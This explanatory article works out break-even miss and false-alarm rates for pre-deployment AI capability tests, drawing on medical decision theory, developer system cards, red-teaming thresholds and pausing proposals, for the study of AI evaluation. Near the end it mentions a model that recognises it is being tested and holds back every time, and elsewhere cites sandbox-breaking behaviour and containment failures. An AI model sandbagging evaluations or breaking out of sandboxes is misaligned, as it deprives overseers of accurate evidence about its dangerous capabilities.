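# Break-even error rates for pre-deployment AI testing

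## What does it mean for an AI test to pay for itself?

Pre-deployment testing checks an AI model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. The main tool is the *capability test*, which evaluates whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a pathogen. Under a *test-then-deploy* policy, a developer or regulator runs the test, releases the model if it passes, and withholds or restricts it if the test flags it.

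These tests pass some dangerous models and flag some safe ones. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), by practitioners at the firm Pattern Labs, a test that misses a critical capability can lead to a very risky release, while one that is too strict deprives people of a useful model and erodes trust in later warnings. Testing also takes money, staff and time.

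So a test can be worse than no test. Past a certain error rate, the decision maker would do better to skip it and release the model, or to skip it and withhold the model. Whichever of those two the decision maker would have chosen without a test is the *fallback action*. A test pays for itself if test-then-deploy has a lower expected loss than the fallback action, counting the cost of the test. (Expected loss is the average loss, with each possible loss weighted by its probability.)

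### The decision and its vocabulary

In the simplest version of the problem, the model either has the dangerous capability or lacks it, and nobody knows which. The decision maker can release the model, withhold it, or test it first.

An impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous, because it may do little for someone who wants to cause harm. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. By that standard, a good explanation of uranium enrichment is little help to a person with no centrifuges.

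Testing a model then has four possible outcomes:

| | The model is dangerous | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The model passes** | Miss: probability β, loss D | Correct pass: probability 1 − α, no loss |
| **The test flags the model** | Correct flag: probability 1 − β, no loss | False alarm: probability α, loss W |

The *miss rate*, β, or false-negative rate, is the probability that a dangerous model passes the test. The *false-alarm rate*, α, or false-positive rate, is the probability that the test flags a safe model. The probabilities in each column add up to 100% because each column covers only one kind of model. The table doesn't show how common dangerous models are, so we also need the *prior*, p, which is the probability, before testing, that this model has the dangerous capability.

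D is the loss from releasing a dangerous model. It should include only harm that the release adds, since an attacker who already has an equally good tool gains nothing from a second one. W is the research, products and revenue lost by withholding a safe model. If a flagged model is only restricted, W is the loss from those restrictions, which will usually be smaller. The loss from running the test, including the delay, is c, and the decision maker bears it whatever the result. All three have to be in the same unit, though it doesn't much matter which.

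A test's error rates depend partly on the *pass mark*, the score that separates a pass from a flag. A stricter pass mark catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. Error rates also depend on *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. If testers give up too early, a dangerous model can look harmless.

### How likely is a model that passed to be dangerous?

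People easily confuse the miss rate with the chance that a model which passed is dangerous. The two can be far apart.

Suppose that p = 10%, β = 20% and α = 10%. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of any real risk. Now imagine 1,000 models to which they apply. A hundred are dangerous, and 20 of those pass. The other 900 are safe, and 810 of those pass. That makes 830 passes, of which 20 are dangerous, or about 2.4%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

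P(dangerous | pass) = pβ / [pβ + (1 − p)(1 − α)] = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81) ≈ 2.4%

So if a test misses one dangerous model in five, a model that passes still has roughly a one-in-forty chance of being dangerous. Most of that reassurance comes from the prior, since the model was probably safe before anyone tested it. With the same test, the chance of danger after a pass would be about 18% if the prior were 50%, and about 0.2% if it were 1%. A developer who reports only that a model passed therefore leaves out the prior, which readers need to judge the remaining risk.

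The miss rate affects the chance of danger after a pass much more than the false-alarm rate does. Doubling the miss rate to 40% nearly doubles that chance, to 4.7%. Tripling the false-alarm rate to 30% instead raises it only to 3.1%. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on probability for physicians, shows the same pattern for medical tests, where the false-positive rate has little effect on the meaning of a negative result. False alarms do harm by keeping safe models out of use.

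### A test must be able to change the action

Physicians have long faced this kind of choice. One of the primer's two founding principles is that they should order a test only if its result could change what they do, and this applies directly to AI testing.

Its example is a patient whose chest pain has all the typical features of heart disease. Before any test, the probability of coronary artery disease is about 90%. An abnormal exercise test raises it to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. But most physicians would start medical treatment at a probability well below 76%. The patient gets the same treatment either way, so the test has no value for that decision, even though it carries information about the disease.

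Let q be the probability that an AI model is dangerous, given its test result. The expected loss is qD from releasing the model and (1 − q)W from withholding it. These are equal when q = W / (D + W). The decision maker should withhold the model if q is above this threshold and release it if q is below. (The primer has an equivalent formula for when to treat a patient.) A test can be useful only if a pass and a flag would put q on opposite sides of the threshold.

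Of the 1,000 imaginary models, 20 dangerous and 810 safe ones pass the test, which is 40.5 safe models for each dangerous one. If releasing a dangerous model is more than 40.5 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the decision maker should withhold even a model that passes. The other 170 models are flagged, of which 80 are dangerous and 90 are safe. If releasing a dangerous model is less than 1.125 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the decision maker should release even a flagged model. The test can change a sensible decision only if the ratio of the two harms is between 1.125 and 40.5. Outside that range, it is a waste of money, however carefully the testers carry it out.

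This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a test might occasionally change the action and still cost more than the improvement is worth.

### Asking how bad the error rates would have to be

All of this would be routine if somebody knew β and α, but even in medicine they are hard to determine. The primer lists 13 studies of how well CT scans detect the spread of lung cancer to the lymph nodes in the chest. The share of true cases that the scans detected ranged from 29% in one study to 95% in others, even though the researchers could compare each scan with a more definitive procedure.

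AI testers usually have nothing comparable. A definitive test of whether a model lets a novice make a pathogen would require a novice to try it with real materials. Musheno points out that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories, classified networks or real crises, and that they should not do so after recent containment failures. Researchers have measured error rates, but only for particular tests under particular conditions.

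In *threshold analysis*, the analyst solves for the value of an uncertain input at which the preferred decision changes, instead of estimating that input. The primer does this for the probability of disease by filling in every other number and setting the expected value of treating equal to that of not treating. Solving for the miss rate in the same way gives the *break-even miss rate*, β\*, at which test-then-deploy and the fallback action have equal expected loss.

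Two ratios simplify the algebra. The *stakes ratio*, R = pD / ((1 − p)W), is the expected loss from releasing the model untested divided by the expected loss from withholding it untested. The *relative test cost*, k = c / ((1 − p)W), is the cost of the test divided by the same expected loss from withholding.

In a *tipping-point analysis*, the analyst varies one or more assumptions until the conclusion reverses, then judges whether the values that reversed it are plausible. If a test would stop being worthwhile only at a miss rate above 90%, and nobody who knows the test thinks it could be that poor, the decision maker can run it without learning the true rate. If the conclusion instead reverses at 15%, and informed guesses run from 5% to 40%, the plausible range includes values on both sides of the break-even point, and the arithmetic alone won't settle whether to run the test. Working out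 what error rates would reverse the conclusion is often easier than finding out what they are, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty.

### How tests feed into releases in late 2026

Large developers release each major model with a *system card*, which describes the tests they ran and what they concluded. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) shows how a test result leads to a release decision.

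Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, defines the two capability levels Anthropic uses to judge chemical and biological risk. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 from the higher level. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used on its Fable models.

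In the vocabulary above, that is a flag at CB-1, which led to restrictions, and a pass at CB-2, which avoided stricter ones. If Opus 5.5 can replace those experts, the pass was a miss. If it could not help anyone make a known weapon, the flag was a false alarm, and the restrictions are hindering biologists with legitimate questions. Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

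The false-alarm rate, α, concerns the verdict on the model as a whole. Anthropic also writes about reducing a "false-positive rate", but it uses that term for its classifiers, the filters that block individual requests once a model is in use.

### What the simple version leaves out

The table has two kinds of model, two results and one decision maker. Reality is messier on each count.

Danger comes in degrees and depends on who is using the model. The same model may add little for a novice without a laboratory but a good deal for a well-equipped group. The reasonable approach is to run the calculation separately for each level of each capability, just as Anthropic reaches separate verdicts on CB-1 and CB-2. Even then, a single miss rate hides some variation, because a model barely over the threshold is presumably easier to miss than one far beyond it. Similarly, according to the primer, a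 medical test may be worse at detecting a disease in its early stages.

Test results come in degrees, and experts have to turn them into a verdict. Gekker and colleagues want the boundary between passing and failing agreed while the test is being designed, so that nobody is arguing about it once the scores are in. Current practice falls short of that. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's card for its November models. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but he complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed the verdict. Without a stated pass mark, it is hard to say what β would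 refer to.

Developers can also release a model with restrictions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The general public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards, and organizations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI likewise releases models that its own tests have flagged. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of evaluations for two levels of biological danger, High and Critical. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated both models High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, and released them with its strongest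 safeguards so far. The arithmetic still works if "withhold" means "restrict", provided that D and W describe the restrictions actually in use. However, a restricted model can still do some harm, so the loss after a correct flag may be higher than the zero assumed in the table.

The single decision maker may be the least realistic of these assumptions. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an industry in which the companies that build the models still do much of the testing themselves. Outsiders also test some models before release, as the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the evaluation group METR did with the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. But the developer earns the revenue from a release, while people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a bad one. A company that counts only its own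 share of D and a regulator that counts all of it can agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether a test is worth running.

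## How is the break-even error rate calculated?

The calculation compares the expected losses of releasing a model untested, withholding it untested, and testing it first.

Releasing untested has an expected loss of pD, and withholding untested has one of (1 − p)W. Under test-then-deploy, a dangerous model may pass, with probability pβ and loss D, or the test may flag a safe model, with probability (1 − p)α and loss W. The decision maker also pays c in every case. Altogether:

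- release untested: pD
- withhold untested: (1 − p)W
- test-then-deploy: pβD + (1 − p)αW + c

### The lower of two lines

Dividing everything by (1 − p)W turns each loss into a multiple of the expected loss from withholding untested. In those units withholding costs 1, releasing costs R, and testing costs Rβ + α + k. A test therefore beats releasing if Rβ + α + k < R, and it beats withholding if Rβ + α + k < 1. Solving for β gives the miss rate at which the test breaks even against each alternative:

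- against releasing: β = 1 − (α + k)/R
- against withholding: β = 1/R − (α + k)/R

Picture a square with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the miss rate up the side. A perfect test sits in the bottom left corner. Each equation draws a straight line across the square: call them the *release line* and the *withhold line*. They are parallel, because both fall by 1/R for every unit of α. A test pays for itself only if it lies below both lines, which means below the lower one. So the break-even miss rate is

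β\* = min(1, 1/R) − (α + k)/R

where min(1, 1/R) is whichever of 1 and 1/R is smaller.

The lower line always belongs to the fallback action. If R is above 1, releasing untested is worse than withholding untested, so a sensible decision maker without a test would withhold, and the withhold line is the lower one. If R is below 1, the fallback is to release and the release line is lower. (If law or competition forces someone into the worse fallback, the test only has to beat that one, which is easier.)

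In the formula, α and k appear only as a sum, so the cost of a test has the same effect as extra false alarms. If k is 5%, the break-even miss rate is the same as for a free test with a false-alarm rate five percentage points higher. Each extra percentage point of false alarms lowers the break-even miss rate by 1/R points. If β\* is negative, no test with that false-alarm rate and cost is worth running, even one that never misses.

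### A high-stakes example

Suppose p = 10%, D = 100, W = 1, c = 0.05 and α = 10%. As before, these numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.

Without testing, the expected loss is 10 from releasing and 0.9 from withholding, so the fallback is to withhold. The expected loss from testing is 10β + 0.09 + 0.05. This equals 0.9 when 10β = 0.76, so β\* = 7.6%. The formula gives the same answer, with R ≈ 11.1 and k ≈ 0.056.

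A test that catches nine dangerous models in ten isn't good enough here, because its expected loss is 1.14, compared with 0.9 for withholding the model without testing it. A test that misses 5% of dangerous models has an expected loss of 0.64 and is worth running. One that misses 20% has an expected loss of 2.14, more than twice that of withholding every model.

Withholding models never releases a dangerous one, so a test can improve on it only by letting safe models through, which is worth at most 0.9. False alarms and the cost of the test reduce that value by 0.14, to 0.76. Each percentage point in the miss rate reduces it by another 0.1, so the test breaks even with withholding at a miss rate of 7.6%.

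Better performance on safe models would raise β\* only slightly, to 8.5% if the test never gave a false alarm and to 9% if it were also free. The release line is much higher, at 98.6%, because releasing untested is such a bad option that even a test that missed nearly every dangerous model would be better.

The result is also consistent with the release threshold for the chance of danger, W / (D + W), which here is 1/101, or 0.99%. At a miss rate of 8.1%, a model that passes has a 0.99% chance of being dangerous, so a free test would break even. The cost of the test lowers the break-even miss rate by half a percentage point.

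### A low-stakes example

Now let p = 1% and D = 20, and leave the rest unchanged. Releasing untested has an expected loss of 0.2, against 0.99 for withholding, so the fallback is to release. Testing has an expected loss of 0.2β + 0.099 + 0.05, which equals 0.2 at a break-even miss rate of about 25.5%.

| | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, p | 10% | 1% |
| Loss from releasing a dangerous model, D | 100 | 20 |
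| Expected loss, release untested | 10 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss, withhold untested | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Stakes ratio, R | 11.1 | 0.20 |
| Relative test cost, k | 0.056 | 0.051 |
| Fallback action | Withhold | Release |
| Break-even miss rate, β\* | 7.6% | 25.5% |

In the low-stakes case, false alarms cause most of the loss. Even a perfect test could save no more than 0.2, and with α at 10%, false alarms and the cost of testing use up 0.149 of that. Once α exceeds about 15%, even a test that misses nothing is not worth running. If α were 5% instead of 10%, β\* would roughly double, to 50%. Each percentage point of α lowers β\* by about five points, compared with less than a tenth of a point in the high-stakes case. A tester who can move the pass mark therefore has reason to set it differently in the two cases.

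A test that misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones is barely worth running in the low-stakes example and, surprisingly, not worth running in the high-stakes one. In the low-stakes example, the expected harm is small enough that every model would be released without a test, so even a mediocre test stops some dangerous models. In the high-stakes example, every model would otherwise be withheld, and relying on the same test would release some dangerous ones.

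### Which stakes suit a given test?

A testing team may have a fair idea of its error rates and much less idea of the stakes. In that case it can turn the formula round. For given values of α, β and k, the test pays for itself only if

(α + k)/(1 − β) < R < (1 − α − k)/β

As before, releasing without testing is better below this window, and withholding without testing is better above it. With α = 10%, β = 30% and k = 5%, the window runs from about 0.21 to 2.8. If the prior is 10%, testing is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is between about 1.9 and 25.5 times as bad as withholding a safe one.

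If there is a window, it always includes R = 1. At that point, releasing and withholding have the same expected loss, so information about the model is worth the most. As R moves away from 1, one of the fallbacks becomes more clearly right and the test adds less. Both ends of the window reach 1 when α + β + k = 1, so if the errors and the relative cost add up to 100% or more, no stakes ratio makes the test worthwhile. A coin toss, which flags half the safe models and misses half the dangerous ones, is the limiting case and has no window even if it is free.

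How the break-even miss rate changes with R, for α = 10% and k = 5%:

| R | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β\* | 0% | 25% | 70% | 85% | 42.5% | 8.5% | 0.85% | 0.085% |

Above R = 1 the formula reduces to β\* = (1 − α − k)/R, so a tenfold increase in D cuts the tolerable miss rate to a tenth. This is because the expected harm from each miss grows with D, while the gain from letting safe models through stays the same. At R = 1,000, the test must miss fewer than one in a thousand dangerous models to break even. Anyone who thinks a bad release would be catastrophic, and who is free to withhold the model, therefore needs an almost perfect test, which is somewhat awkward for people who favor testing because the stakes are so high.

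### The same calculation in medicine

Physicians usually solve the same equations for the probability of disease. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived the two probabilities between which a test is worthwhile. Below the lower one, the "testing threshold", disease is so unlikely that the physician should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the "test-treatment threshold", disease is so likely that the physician should treat without testing.

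For an AI model, the dangerous capability takes the place of the disease, and withholding takes the place of treatment. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give both thresholds as formulas that include the cost of the test. With D, W and c in place of the medical quantities, they become:

- testing threshold: p = (αW + c) / (αW + (1 − β)D)
- test-treatment threshold: p = ((1 − α)W − c) / ((1 − α)W + βD)

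In the high-stakes example, a test with a miss rate of 5% would be worth running at any prior between about 0.16% and 14.4%. If the miss rate were 20%, the upper threshold would fall to 4.1% and the lower one would barely change. At a miss rate of 7.6%, the upper threshold is 10%, the prior in the example, so 7.6% is the break-even miss rate for that prior.

Böttcher and Felder also hold the probability of disease fixed and solve for the relative harm of the two mistakes, which gives the medical counterpart of the window for R. (They write that this window widens as the test becomes more costly. That must be a slip, since in their own formulas it narrows.)

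The idea has been traced back to 1884, when the philosopher C. S. Peirce calculated the average profit from forecasting tornadoes. Peirce credited a forecaster with the gain from each tornado correctly predicted and subtracted the loss from each false prediction. He didn't consider places where tornadoes are so likely that people would take precautions anyway, so he had the release line but not the withhold line. Some modern rules also omit the withhold line.

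### How good does a new test have to be?

Measuring a test's accuracy is expensive, so it helps to know beforehand whether even a perfect test would be worthwhile. *Focusing Technology Assessment Using Medical Decision Theory* (Phelps and Mushlin, 1988) proposed two hurdles for new diagnostic devices. The analyst first assumes that the device is perfect and asks whether its information would be worth the cost, compared with the "preferred fallback action" without it. Researchers measure the device's real accuracy and repeat the calculation only if it clears this first hurdle. The National Academies' *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests* recommends the first hurdle as one possible way to decide which studies to fund, because if an ideal test isn't worth the money, a real one won't be either.

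The first condition for an AI test to be worth running is that c is smaller than both pD and (1 − p)W. Both worked examples meet it, since c is 0.05 and the smaller of the two losses is 0.2 in the low-stakes example and 0.9 in the other. If c were 0.25, no test would be worth running in the low-stakes example, so there would be no reason to measure error rates.

Once a test has cleared the first hurdle, analysts can map its "challenge region", Phelps and Mushlin's term for all the combinations of error rates that would make the test worthwhile. *Cost-effectiveness of cerebrospinal biomarkers for the diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease* (Lee, Sposato and colleagues, 2017) maps this region for tests on patients whose brain scans had not settled the diagnosis. Analysts can use its results to check the simple formula against a much more elaborate model.

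Lee and colleagues valued a year of life in full health at $50,000. The test costs $463, and they put the discomfort of the lumbar puncture at 0.008 of a healthy year, which makes c about $863. A correct diagnosis saves $9,954 in lifetime costs and adds 0.248 healthy years, so missing a patient loses about $22,350. Treating someone who doesn't have Alzheimer's wastes $11,345. The test detects 69.8% of cases and has a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. With those numbers, the formula for the testing threshold gives about 9.4%, the share of patients who must have Alzheimer's for the test to be worthwhile. Lee and colleagues got 9.1% from a simulation that followed patients month by month through stages of the disease, changes of treatment and moves into nursing homes.

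The challenge region, drawn for groups in which 7.5%, 12.7%, 15% and 30% of patients have the disease, grows as the disease becomes more common. On the same figures, a test with no false alarms would have to detect 51% of cases in the 7.5% group, but only 13% in the 30% group.

Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, set out the same reasoning as a way to choose accuracy targets for new cancer tests. Researchers in that field often aim for high sensitivity and specificity without a reason for any particular number. Stockley, Akhand and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of MCM5 as a novel non-invasive aid*, call the method the Pepe model, after one of its co-authors, and write it as a single inequality. In the notation of the break-even formula, it is

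(1 − β)/α > (1 − p)W / (pD) = 1/R

The left side is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Pepe's rule can be rearranged into the release line with k = 0, so it shows when a free test is better than doing nothing.

In *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research*, Kerr (2021) calculates the minimum ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate for three medical tests. The ratio is 3.85 for a test that picks out which early-stage colon cancer patients should have chemotherapy, 2.66 for one that chooses women to have extra mammograms between routine screenings, and 444 for a blood test that sends women straight to surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. The last ratio is so high because only 25 women in 100,000 develop ovarian cancer each year. It drops to 10.6 if women have an ultrasound scan between the blood test and surgery, and the scan's errors are independent of the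 blood test's.

Kerr concedes that the hard part is getting anyone to state the relative harm of the two errors. One approach is to ask how many healthy people it would be acceptable to investigate to find one case. An AI regulator could similarly ask how many safe models it would withhold to stop one dangerous one. In the high-stakes example, the answer is 100.

Starting from such a tolerance also shows that "high accuracy" means little by itself. In *Early Detection of Ovarian Cancer*, Skates (2020) points out that specificities of 90% and 99.8% both sound high, but the false-alarm rate is fifty times higher at 90%. He starts from a limit of ten operations per cancer found, aims for five, and calculates that a blood test would need 98% specificity if a scan followed it.

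The same test can be far too inaccurate for one purpose and reasonable for another. Stockley and colleagues studied a urine test for endometrial and ovarian cancer. Its detection rate was 3.64 times its false-alarm rate for endometrial cancer and 2.55 times for ovarian cancer. Screening women without symptoms would have required ratios of about 303 and 250, while diagnosing women already referred for symptoms required only 3.2. Stockley and colleagues call the test "broadly equivalent" to what diagnosis requires, which slightly overstates its performance for ovarian cancer, where its ratio fell short.

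Pepe's rule suits screening, because a healthy person without a test would normally get no treatment. It is a poor guide when the stakes are high, because it only compares using the test with releasing the model untested, and almost any test is then better. In the high-stakes example, 1/R is 0.09, so a test with a 10% false-alarm rate would satisfy the rule even if it missed 99% of dangerous models.

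### When the fallback is to act

The withhold line matters more in *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* (Cruz and Korthauer, 2025), because the fallback there was to investigate everyone. Cruz and Korthauer asked whether Galleri, a blood test for many kinds of cancer, could spare some British patients an urgent referral to a specialist. They used results from 5,461 people who had already been urgently referred because of their symptoms.

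The British guideline recommends referral if the risk of cancer is at least 3%. Cruz and Korthauer took that threshold as a value judgment that missing a cancer is 97/3, or 32.3, times as bad as an unnecessary referral. They then counted the unnecessary referrals that the blood test would avoid and subtracted 32.3 for each cancer it would miss. Because the accuracy figures came from a limited number of patients, they repeated the calculation over 10,000 plausible combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity.

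| Suspected cancer | Net unnecessary referrals avoided per 100,000 patients | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All groups together | 18,005 | 4,231 to 30,677 |
| Gynecologic | 33,121 | 7,704 to 54,131 |
| Upper digestive tract | 62,501 | 40,195 to 79,175 |
| Lower digestive tract | 25,414 | 4,409 to 43,611 |

For all groups together, the probability that the test was better than both referring everyone and referring nobody was 99.4%. It was only 27.4% for patients with nonspecific symptoms, such as unexplained weight loss, and virtually zero for suspected lung cancer. It was high for each of the other three groups in the table.

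After a negative result, a gynecologic patient's cancer risk was 1.9%, low enough to skip referral, which the guideline recommends at 3%. A lung patient's risk was still 11.4%, even though the test detected 70.8% of lung-pathway cancers and only 49.1% of gynecologic ones. The lung patients' risk stayed higher because 29.8% of them had cancer, compared with 3.7% of the gynecologic patients.

Cruz and Korthauer also mapped the combinations of sensitivity and specificity that would make a test useful in each group. For lung patients, even a test with no false positives would need a sensitivity above 92.8%. For gynecologic patients, a highly specific test could be useful with a sensitivity as low as 30%.

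The lung figure comes from the break-even formula with α and k both set to zero. With a prevalence of 30% and a miss 32.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, R is about 13.9. The tolerable miss rate is 1/R, or 7.2%, which means a sensitivity of 92.8%. This R is close to the 11.1 in the high-stakes AI example. In the gynecologic group, R is only about 1.2, which is close to the point where a test can help most.

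The original researchers looked mainly at sensitivity and concluded that the test generally needed more work, except for the upper digestive tract. Cruz and Korthauer's calculation is more favorable for two other groups, but this depends on the 3% threshold. At 2%, which makes a miss 49 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the test had a high probability of being useful only for the upper digestive tract, where it would avoid a net 46,628 referrals per 100,000 patients (interval 12,738 to 71,481). Cruz and Korthauer also left out the price of the test, about $950. Including it would shrink every region of useful accuracy.

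### An equivalent threshold for AI red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to see whether it will produce something harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much evidence of safety a developer needs from a red-team exercise that finds no harm. The answer depends on a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a clean result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe. For a test with a pass and a flag, that ratio is β/(1 − α). The developer should release the model only if the ratio is no higher than a threshold, τ:

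τ = 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

The loss ratio is the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If the delay causes the same loss as withholding a safe model, this ratio is D/W. Multiplying the loss ratio by the prior odds, p/(1 − p), gives R. Then τ = 1/R and the rule becomes β/(1 − α) ≤ 1/R, which is the withhold line with no test cost.

In Kaur's own example, a regulator considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds. This makes τ 0.01, so a test with a 10% false-alarm rate could miss at most 0.9% of dangerous models. In the high-stakes example, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and τ is 0.09. The highest acceptable miss rate is 8.1%, or 7.6% once the cost of the test is included. Kaur then converts τ into the number of prompts a tester would need.

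Pepe's rule and Kaur's threshold both use 1/R, but Pepe's rule is for deciding whether a flag is strong enough evidence to stop a release that would otherwise go ahead, while Kaur's threshold is for deciding whether a pass is strong enough evidence to allow a release that would otherwise not happen. Kaur's threshold is no help when the stakes are low, because the developer would release the model anyway. In the low-stakes example, τ is almost 5, so even a worthless test, with a likelihood ratio of 1, would satisfy it.

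Readers who go from one source to another should watch the letters, which change meaning:

| Letter | Break-even formula | Kerr | Kaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Stakes ratio | Lowest risk at which to act, W/(D + W) | — |
| r | — | Cost–benefit ratio, W/D | Acceptable harm rate divided by the elevated one |
| L | — | — | Loss ratio, D/W |
| p | Prior | — | Harm rate |

Kaur's likelihood ratios also show what a developer gains by repeating a test. Suppose a red-team exercise finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. A single clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which isn't quite low enough to justify release in the high-stakes example. Two independent clean results have a ratio of about 0.012, which is easily low enough. If the developer withholds the model after a flag in either run, the combined miss rate falls to 1% and the false-alarm rate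 rises to 19%. Each run adds 0.05 to the loss, so the developer runs the second exercise only if the model passes the first. This lowers the expected loss from 1.14 to about 0.36, well below the 0.9 from withholding the model without testing it.

This calculation assumes that repeat tests are independent. Kaur counts a repeat as independent only if it uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the earlier test. Even that may not be enough, because a model that recognizes it is being tested could hold back every time. The developer would then pay for a second test that misses the same dangerous models as the first.

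## How does the answer depend on what would happen without the test?

In the high-stakes example, a test with a 10% false-alarm rate is better than releasing the model untested if its miss rate is below 98.6%, but better than withholding the model untested only if its miss rate is below 7.6%. Between those two figures, the test is worth running only if the decision maker would otherwise release the model.

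| Miss rate | Expected loss with the test | Saving compared with releasing untested (10) | Saving compared with withholding untested (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 9.36 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 2.14 | 7.86 | −1.24 |
| 50% | 5.14 | 4.86 | −4.24 |
| 90% | 9.14 | 0.86 | −8.24 |

A test that misses half of all dangerous models would nearly halve the expected loss for a developer who would have released the model without the test, but it would multiply the expected loss by almost six for a developer who would have withheld the model.

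A developer who believed these numbers and could choose freely would withhold, so only the 7.6% would matter. Regulators and outside evaluators often have to guess what the developer would do. Let f be the probability that the developer would release the model if nobody tested it. The expected loss without a test is then 10f + 0.9(1 − f). Setting this equal to the expected loss with the test, 10β + 0.14, gives

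β\* = 0.076 + 0.91f

Each ten-percentage-point increase in f, the chance that the model would be released untested, raises the tolerable miss rate by about nine points. A regulator should want a test that misses 20% of dangerous models if f is above roughly 14%, and one that misses half of them if f is above 47%. So two people can agree on a test's miss rate and still disagree about running it, because one expects the model to be released regardless.

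### Tests as a brake on release

Weak tests look best to people who expect models to be released unless something stops them. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme with a similar default for developers of the most advanced models. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and work continues as long as no model fails. If a model fails, its developer pauses some research and development, and other developers hear about the failure and pause related work. They analyze the capability, add precautions, and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

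Under a scheme like this, a miss does no more harm than having no test, since the developer would have gone ahead anyway, and catching any dangerous model is a gain. With the high-stakes numbers, even a test that misses 90% of dangerous models reduces the expected loss from 10 to 9.14, so the claim that a weak test is better than nothing has some merit.

The claim depends on the stakes as well as the fallback, though. In the low-stakes example, the developer would also release without a test, but a test that misses half the dangerous models raises the expected loss from 0.2 to about 0.25, because false alarms and the cost of testing outweigh the harm the test prevents.

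The claim also fails if a pass persuades someone to release a model they would otherwise have held back. *Coordinated Pausing* has a version of this problem. Before a pause, developers continue by default, so a weak test does little damage. After a failed test they hold back by default, so the same weak test should not be used to decide whether they can resume. The test for resuming has to meet the much stricter limit, which is 7.6% with these numbers.

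Some proposals don't make clear whether an untested model would be released or withheld. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Dario Amodei wants binding rules that would require rigorous testing of advanced models, as for cars, airplanes and drugs. He wants a model's release "blocked or reversed" if it falls short of high safety standards. A new drug is withheld until a regulator approves it. But a government can only reverse a release that has already happened, so Amodei's rules might allow some models to be released before approval.

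### What a pass can justify

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, start from the opposite default. They argue that regulators should halt development if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions behind the tests.

For a model that already exists, they list three such assumptions: the testers have thought of every relevant threat, a model that can't do the tasks in the test also can't do the more complex dangerous task, and the testers have brought out everything the model can do that matters for the threat. If any of these is false, a dangerous model may pass.

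Their follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), goes further and argues that a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws in a security benchmark. When researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

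Yet Barnett and Thiergart also think that developers should probably run tests whose assumptions they can't justify. This makes sense if the break-even rate is 98.6% when the model would be released without the test and 7.6% when it would be withheld. A test that misses half of all dangerous models is then worth running if the developer would release the model anyway, but a pass doesn't justify releasing a model that the developer would otherwise withhold.

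For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with "very high probability". In the high-stakes example, suppose a test misses 5% of dangerous models if its assumptions hold and all of them if the assumptions fail. The assumptions must then hold with a probability of at least 97.3% for the test to beat withholding.

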